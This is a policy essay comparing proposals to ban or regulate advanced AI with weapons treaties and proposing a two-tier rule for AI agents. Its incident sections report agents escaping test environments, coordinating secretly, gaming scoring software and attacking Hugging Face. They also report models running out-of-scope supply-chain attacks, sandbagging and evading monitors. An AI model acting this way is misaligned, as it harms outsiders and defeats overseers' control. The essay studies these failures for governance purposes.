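The gate-closure plan sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it can only drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matches experts at one narrow task. GPT-4 is general, but the plan doesn't class it as strong in autonomy or intelligence. The plan focuses mainly on systems that are strong in all three, such as an agent that can do most of a skilled professional's computer work with little supervision.

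A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. Without the second condition, a developer could avoid the label by selling the model and its tools separately.

The plan has five tiers. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

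| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on risk, human control and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
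| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The plan's author calls the whole package a prohibition on full human-level general AI, but tier 3 would allow a company to train and release such a system if it could provide the required guarantees. The plan therefore works as a ban only while no company can provide them. The only outright prohibition is in tier 4, which depends on compute.

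This proposal resembles the ban Stop Killer Robots wanted on any weapons system that nobody could use while meeting the conditions. The AI proposal requires the developer to prove control, whereas the draft elements on weapons mostly recommend ways to achieve it.

Companies would also face strict liability for the most dangerous systems, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable, or that its compute was at most a tenth of the caps. The author wants liability rules partly because lawmakers could introduce them before regulators write detailed safety standards.

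The 10²⁷ cap covers more than a single training run. If a company uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it has to count the computation that went into both. Suppose it trains the large model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one with 2 × 10²⁶. Each is below the cap, but the total for the small model is 1.1 × 10²⁷, so the plan would ban that model. Without this rule, a company could build a very capable model in stages and report only the computation for the last stage.

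The second cap limits how fast a system can run after training. It is meant to stop an AI system from working so fast that people can't follow it. The limit of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The United States would first ask companies to stop training above the cap, and it would register every run above 10²⁵ operations. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would later receive reports directly from the hardware and could help states raise or lower the caps.

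### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits. Let C(x) be the number of operations used to train a model x:

- **C(x) > 10²⁴:** nobody may train the model.
- **10²² < C(x) ≤ 10²⁴:** the coalition must approve and monitor the training.
- **C(x) ≤ 10²²:** no approval or monitoring.

This has the same form as a two-tier rule on weapons, but the test does not depend on where or how people will use the model. The draft exempts safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving car software.

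The ban applies to new training, so companies could keep running existing models. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, must destroy nearly all their mines. Leaving current AI in use would make the agreement easier to accept but would also leave large numbers of powerful chips in operation.

The draft therefore prohibits anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in total, which gives these minimum training times:

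- **To reach 10²² operations:** 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
- **To reach 10²⁴ operations:** 100 times as long, or about two years.

In practice, training would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone with 16 chips could fairly easily train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would need years of uninterrupted training to reach the banned range. Several hidden clusters working together would shorten that time, so the coalition would also trace new chips from the factory and use intelligence services to find existing ones.

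The United States and China would initially be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, though it could admit others. The council could change the limits much faster than the 128 parties to the CCW can reach consensus. But other states would have little say over rules that restrict their own research, which would be hard to accept for countries such as India that already worry about limits on emerging technology.

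If a country broke the rules or refused to join, coalition members could use diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt its AI development by other means. This enforcement is much harsher than anything in the agreed elements on weapons, and it could itself cause a serious conflict.

### Existing models under the two compute limits

The table compares four models with the two bans. Scher and colleagues give the first two figures, based on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are also Epoch AI's estimates, since companies often don't publish how much compute they used.

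| Model | Estimated training operations | Compared with the 10²⁴ limit | Compared with the 10²⁷ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times the limit | 0.4% of the cap |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times the limit | 0.5% of the cap |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times the limit | 2% of the cap |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times the limit | 50% of the cap |

The MIRI draft would bar companies from training any of these four models again from scratch, while the gate-closure plan would place all four below its outright ban. GPT-4 would be in tier 1, which sets no training conditions of its own, but the developer would still have to register the training run because it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the largest models of 2026 may be closer to the cap or above it.

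The two proposals' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000, mainly because they serve different purposes. In the gate-closure plan, the compute limit is a backstop against superintelligence, and the lower tiers deal with systems that are already dangerous. The MIRI draft relies mainly on compute limits. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

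### Compute as a proxy for control

Inspectors can estimate compute before anyone has trained the model. Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of full speed for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

An inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they will run can tell that this is ten times the MIRI limit. Testing whether people can control a model requires a finished model, and by then the developer will have spent a great deal of money and will want to release it. An agent may also behave differently when it expects monitoring.

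The weakness of compute limits is that compute does not measure how well people can control a system. The gate-closure plan calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be wrong. A chatbot trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations may have no tools, so it does nothing more once its user closes the window. An agent trained with 5 × 10²³ operations may have access to a company's servers and keep working after somebody tells it to stop. The MIRI draft would ban the chatbot but would allow the agent if the coalition approved its training.

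The metal-signal standard in the 1996 mine rules is a much better proxy than a limit of 10²⁴ operations for AI models, since it is easy to measure and closely related to what clearance teams need. A model's operations can also be measured, but keeping them below the limit doesn't make an agent obey. The best argument for the limit is that a weaker agent may do less damage when it disobeys and may be easier to stop.

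Compute limits also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continues, the compute that produces the capability of a 10²⁴ model today will be, after t years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After about 4.2 years, training a model as capable as one now at the edge of the ban would take fewer than 10²² operations, so somebody could do it without approval. At the same rate, a model trained at the 10²⁷ cap three years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations today.

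The coalition could respond by lowering its limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this undesirable and doubt it would be possible. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

This is the main reason they want to restrict research as well as training. In their draft, states would stop work on better general-purpose training methods, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known techniques. A compute limit without these restrictions would be easier to accept, but it might last only a few years.

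Developers can also improve a system's results by letting it do more computation while it answers, which Scher and colleagues recognise as a possible weakness in their approach. The gate-closure plan's speed cap partly addresses this, but regulators would have to decide what counts as one system. In July 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. If regulators counted each agent separately, a swarm's combined speed could exceed the cap many times over even if every agent stayed within it.

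### Objections to banning advanced AI

Scher and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal and answer them. Independent critics might put some of these more forcefully.

The most basic objection to a ban is that the danger is too uncertain to justify such a drastic measure. Proponents reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

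The survey shows that serious concern is common in the field, but it doesn't measure the danger, and most respondents gave a lower figure. The case for a ban also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. If an agreement lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 8%, because some country might still build superintelligence in secret, the benefit would be two percentage points. That could still be worth a great deal, but it is much less than the headline figure suggests.

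Another objection is that governments will never agree. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building before a full halt. Understanding may not be enough, though. The Security Council meeting dealt directly with loss of control, and the United States still used it to warn against global governance. The gate-closure plan answers part of the American objection, since countries could enforce shared rules through their own laws without giving power to a global body.

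Governments could also wait for clearer evidence of danger. The argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and stopping training is much easier than controlling a dangerous model that already exists. Once one exists, governments would have to police everyone running it as well as everyone training its successors. This is a strong argument for preparing early, for example by keeping track of chips, but a weaker one for any particular limit. The uncertainty that makes a limit of 10²⁷ look risky also makes it hard to show that 10²⁴ is low enough.

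A ban would also give up benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead in AI. The American argument against banning autonomous weapons is similar: a ban could hold back more precise weapons. Keeping existing models in use would limit the loss at first, but a halt might last for decades, and the loss would grow if better AI could have produced new medicines. A shorter pause might give up less, but Scher and colleagues doubt it would be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

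Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do much of the safety research. But people would then have to trust the AI's work on a problem they had not yet solved themselves, and an AI capable enough to help much might already be hard to control.

Critics also worry that tracking chips and interviewing researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Even if that is true, a government could still use these powers against researchers for political reasons. The safeguards Scher and colleagues suggest, such as narrow legal authority and control shared among several countries, would therefore be essential, but agreeing on them could be as hard as agreeing on the compute limits.

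Other critics may think the MIRI draft is too lenient because it lets countries keep their AI chips. A government that broke the agreement could switch a large data centre from running existing models to training a new one, leaving others little time to respond. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a government by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and they rely on inspectors to notice a switch and on other governments to act before training finishes.

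## Applying the structure to a general AI agent

The central ban in the weapons elements deals directly with control, whereas compute limits apply regardless of whether people can stop an agent. The table compares the weapons elements with other rules and proposals that ban some systems and regulate the rest.

| | Weapons elements, 2026 | Mine rules, 1996 | EU AI Act | Gate-closure plan and MIRI draft |
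|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator | Landmines, with the strictest rules for anti-personnel mines | AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU market | Advanced AI models, whatever their use |
| **Test for the ban** | In the drafts, effects in attack that people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires | Anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, or that soldiers scatter from a distance without a reliable timer | Listed practices, such as social scoring, and certain sexual images if safeguards are inadequate | Compute above a fixed limit |
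| **Conditions on the rest** | Human judgement and control, limits on area and duration, deactivation, testing | A guarded fence or a reliable timer, records, warnings | Risk management, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | Registration or approval, and in the gate-closure plan a guarantee of human control for the strongest systems |
| **Reach over development** | Little, mainly legal reviews and testing | Design standards, such as a minimum metal signal | Design duties that providers must meet before sale | Control over training, and in the MIRI draft over research |
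| **Exemptions** | Policing and other uses outside armed conflict | Older mines for up to nine years | Military and national security uses, and most research and testing before sale | In the MIRI draft, existing models and safe, specialised AI |

The AI proposals call for judging a model once, regardless of where people later use it. A ban that depends on circumstances, like the one in the weapons elements, suits agents better because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

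### An illustrative rule

The following two-tier rule is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It adapts the central ban and the main conditions in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025. "Deploying" an agent here means putting it to work for a user or customer.

- **Scope:** The rule covers all general AI agents.
- **Ban:** Nobody may deploy an agent if the people responsible for it cannot anticipate and limit its effects in the circumstances of its deployment.
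- **Bounds:** For every other agent, the operator must set the task, the tools and the duration in advance.
- **No self-expansion:** The agent must not be able to widen its own task, permissions or running time without a person's approval.
- **Shutdown:** A person must be able to stop the agent, and any other agents it has started, before it does serious harm.
- **Testing:** The operator must test the agent with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and test it again after any significant change.
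- **Responsibility:** A named person must answer for each deployment and keep a record of what the agent did.

The ban for agents has the same form as the central ban on weapons, but the circumstances now include the agent's task, tools, permissions, running time and safeguards.

The weapons draft mostly recommends its measures, but the illustration makes them compulsory because an operator in a hurry could ignore a recommendation. The illustration is also stricter about shutdown. The draft accepts a self-destruct timer in place of a way to recall the weapon, but the equivalent for an agent, such as a session that expires after an hour, wouldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

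The testing condition matters because the other conditions depend on knowing what an agent might do. According to the UN transcript, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the weapons talks, similarly said when presenting the agreed elements that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

### A booking agent and a coding agent

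Suppose a travel company's agent can connect to only 20 approved airline and hotel sites. It pays with a card with a €2,000 limit, and the company's server ends each session after an hour.

The company can list most of what might go wrong, such as the agent booking the wrong dates, paying twice, or sending passport details to the wrong hotel. The bank will decline any payment over the limit, whatever the agent does. The ban therefore doesn't apply, and the company only has to meet the conditions.

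The limits have to work for all the agents together as well as for each one. If the company runs 1,000 sessions a day and a faulty update makes every agent spend its full €2,000 on the wrong trips, the loss could reach €2 million in a day. The company could prevent this with a daily limit on total spending.

A hotel's web page might also contain hidden instructions that divert the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, as significantly more robust to these attacks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions. The comparison comes from the developer and doesn't show how often Astra still fails, but the card limit protects the customer even when it does.

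The rule gives a different result for a coding agent with open internet access. Suppose a small firm asks one to fix a fault in its website. The agent can visit any site, install software and publish code under the firm's name. The firm can't list the outside systems the agent might affect or limit what happens to them. It could tell the agent to "work only on our website", but that limit holds only if the agent follows it.

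A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how such a limit can fail. In July 2026, AISI asked agents to break into simulated networks and gave them live internet access. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

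According to AISI's incident report, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

The coding agent's task doesn't involve attacking anything, so it would probably stray less often. Even so, the firm has little basis for claiming it can limit the agent's effects, so the ban would probably apply. The firm could move the agent into the regulation tier by allowing connections only to documentation sites and trusted software libraries and having a person approve any code before publication. The work would take longer, and the agent might miss a solution on a site it can't open.

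Human staff have open internet access too, but they work at human speed and can lose their jobs or go to prison for breaking into another company. A firm can start a hundred copies of an agent in a minute, and they may all have the same fault.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, in environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these controls, communicated with each other and attacked outside systems.

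The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, and obtained credentials and some private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised communication channel. It found that they first developed a way to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.

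Many agents already had the hidden answer when they attacked Hugging Face. They continued because they had read that the scoring software also checked how an agent had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't make that check. Somebody who knew only the assigned task would have struggled to anticipate that the agents would attack another company when doing so couldn't improve their score.

The OpenAI staff who could stop the runs didn't understand what was happening. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed within days. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days later, after a security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports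 that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

The evidence about these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May warnings and the last six days before the shutdown.

Under the illustrative rule, OpenAI would not have broken the ban, because it hadn't deployed the agents for a user or customer. If the ban covered every running agent, OpenAI would probably have been breaking it from late May at the latest, when some of its staff could see that the limits weren't holding.

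The conditions would have addressed several causes of the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents that drove the incident also used exceptionally large amounts of computation. A firm limit on time or effort would have ended many of their runs earlier.

The condition on self-expansion requires approval from a person because an agent may treat another agent's message as approval. One agent noted in its written reasoning that its task didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face. It paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

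A shutdown procedure is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI's monitoring software examines agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may reflect hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors while investigating the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

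Besides the July incident, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log these incidents and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers.

### The chance of an attack in ten runs

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which agents could attack software outside the scope of a security test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install or build on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

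If p is the chance of an attack in one run, the chance of at least one attack in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten runs:

- **GPT-6 Astra:** 1 − 0.708¹⁰ ≈ 97%.
- **GPT-5.6 Sol:** 1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

Astra is more than four times as likely as Sol to attack in a single run, but only about twice as likely to attack at least once in ten runs. Over 100 runs, both models would almost certainly attack at least once.

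These figures don't predict what would happen in ordinary use. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, so the simulations probably resemble situations in which agents have already misbehaved. Unclear instructions may also have caused some of the attacks. When AISI specified that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally.

The model may also behave differently if it detects a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. Detection is plausible, since in an earlier experiment listed on AISI's blog, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it.

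The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a shared flaw made all ten agents attack together or not at all, the chance of any attack would stay at 29.2%, but each time there would be ten attacks at once. The agents in July were not independent, since they shared discoveries and influenced each other's behaviour.

AISI's July test with live internet access gives a rough comparison. One of the 35 Sol runs (2.9%) went out of scope, which implies about a 25% chance of at least one such run in ten. But one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The test also counted any out-of-scope action, whereas the 6.3% figure counts only completed supply-chain attacks.

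Safeguards would reduce attack rates, but an operator could cancel out much of the benefit by running more agents. If safeguards stopped 99% of Astra's attacks, its rate would fall from 29.2% to 0.292%. The chance of at least one attack would then be about 3% over ten runs and 95% over 1,000.

Tests can also differ on which model is more dangerous. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. If regulators banned any model with a rate above 10%, they would ban Astra but not Sol under AISI's test, and the reverse under OpenAI's.

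Both results could be accurate, because the tests set different tasks. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A rule with a numerical limit would therefore have to specify the test too, as the mine rules specify the metal signal that a detector must receive.

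The right limit also depends on how many agents people run and how bad a failure would be. If an operator plans 10,000 runs and regulators will accept a 1% chance of any attack on an outsider, the rate per run has to be about one in a million:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001

Testers would need about three million runs without an attack to be 95% confident of a rate that low. In December 2026, AISI reported a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, to break into a difficult simulated network (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million. The mine rules' reliability limit of one in a thousand would be much cheaper to test, but it would allow an average of ten attacks in 10,000 runs.

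For serious harm, lawmakers could follow the form of the AI Act's new ban on certain sexual images instead of setting a percentage. A ban would apply if testers could reproduce an attack on an outsider with the agent's normal safeguards on, and it would last until the developer fixed the problem. AISI's rates don't show whether Astra would fail this test, because the safeguards were off. A percentage would work better for minor failures, such as wrong hotel bookings, which are easier to count and compensate.

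### No agreed standard for unacceptable effects

Humanitarian law defines which effects of a weapon commanders have to limit, but no comparable body of law defines the unacceptable effects of an AI agent. Almost every useful agent affects outsiders. A booking agent may take the last room in a hotel, and a sales agent may win a customer from a competitor. An operator can't comply with a duty to "limit effects" without knowing which effects count.

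Perhaps the best reply is that ordinary law already prohibits much of what people fear. Most countries criminalize breaking into computers, fraud and the deliberate destruction of data. Lawmakers could define an unacceptable effect as something that would be a serious offence if the operator did it on purpose. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a duplicate hotel booking.

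This definition works quite well for computer intrusion because the owner's permission marks a fairly clear boundary. It works less well for an agent that legally pressures a lonely customer into buying things, or for thousands of trading agents that each obey the law but together crash a market. Lawmakers could begin with a short list of effects, such as unauthorised access, destruction of data and spending above an agreed limit, and extend it later.

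Humanitarian law doesn't set an exact number for excessive civilian harm either, but armed forces have manuals, legal advisers and decades of practice to help them interpret it. Having this law to build on also made agreement easier in Geneva, where governments such as Türkiye could treat the text as adding nothing new. Governments negotiating over AI agents couldn't treat their text that way, because they would be creating the standard themselves.

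### Open-ended tasks

A munition may hit the wrong vehicle, but people know roughly what kind of damage it will do. An agent told to increase a shop's sales might change the prices, email every customer or hire a contractor. Nobody can test every course of action open to it. AISI says that incidents involving earlier models help it find similar failures in new ones, but that spotting entirely new kinds of failure remains an open technical problem.

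An operator can still limit the damage without predicting every action. A commander can't foresee every vehicle that a munition will meet, but can restrict the area and time in which it operates. Similarly, the shop could give its agent an open-ended task but stop it from sending the emails it drafts or changing prices by more than 5%.

This reply works only if the agent can't get round the limits. In AISI's December test, the agents had to break into the research section of a simulated company network. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. AISI later found that a mistake in the network's set-up had given the agents an easier route than intended. The designers misjudged where the boundary was even with advice from security specialists, and a shop owner is unlikely to do better.

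AISI ran the test with no human defenders and with some standard protections switched off. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result still suggests that operators need to retest the limits they set on an agent whenever they change the model, since a network that stopped Sol did not stop its successor. They also need to allow enough computation in testing, because AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks with more computation.

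### Harm before deployment

A rule on deployment would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The unauthorised communication began in May, during a training run, and the attack happened in a test. AISI's July incident also happened during testing by a public body that exists to make AI safer. The AI Act has a similar gap because it exempts research and testing, and the expert group removed references to design and development from the weapons text.

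Lawmakers could replace "deploy" in the illustrative rule with "run with access to tools", but developers find out what an agent might do partly by running it. If they had to anticipate its effects before the first run, they could never run the tests they need to anticipate those effects. The problem is worse for cybersecurity tests, because evaluators often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do.

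An exception for contained testing would solve much of this. Developers could run a prohibited agent solely to test it, much as the December 2025 weapons draft let states keep a few prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. They would start with a few copies, simulated targets and no internet access, and a person with the authority to end the test would watch it.

OpenAI has introduced some of these precautions voluntarily. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations, and it has isolated its test environments more strongly. A binding rule would stop a company from relaxing such precautions when it fell behind a competitor.

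Containment can still fail. OpenAI had tested and approved the environment that its agents escaped from in July. Monitoring can also fail. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded monitors during simulated sabotage. OpenAI emphasised that these findings came largely from tests designed to provoke evasion.

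Even a test that stays contained may produce something dangerous. In one internal evaluation described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. A testing exception would need to require such reporting.

### One model in both tiers

After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A regulator who approved the model based on its behaviour in the ChatGPT setup would have no assurance about how it behaves without that setup. If the regulator banned the model because of the higher rate, customers would lose a product that might be reasonably safe as deployed in ChatGPT.

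A rule on agents could handle this variation as the weapons ban does, by applying to the circumstances of use. It could also make whoever chooses the agent's tools and permissions responsible for the result.

The number of decisions makes this structure hard to apply to a general AI agent. Commanders plan a limited number of attacks and have lawyers to advise them, whereas an office worker can give an agent access to the company's bank account with one click. If an agent has ten optional tools, users can combine them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, not counting the choice of which files or accounts each tool can reach. No regulator could review all of these combinations for every customer.

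Developers could reduce the number of configurations to test by offering a few standard sets of permissions. One might let an agent read files but not change them, and another might let it spend up to a fixed amount on approved sites. The developer would test each set, and a customer who wanted something different would have to run new tests and accept responsibility. This would resemble the review of modifications in the weapons draft. Small firms would mostly choose a standard set because they couldn't afford the tests.

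The arrangement depends on someone controlling the software that connects a model to its tools. A person who downloads a model can remove the safeguards and connect any tools they like. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those of the agents in July. The illustrative rule would still make the person running such a model responsible for any harm, but it would do little to prevent it. To prevent it, lawmakers would probably need to limit how capable a model can be for developers to publish it, even if training compute is the best proxy they have for capability.
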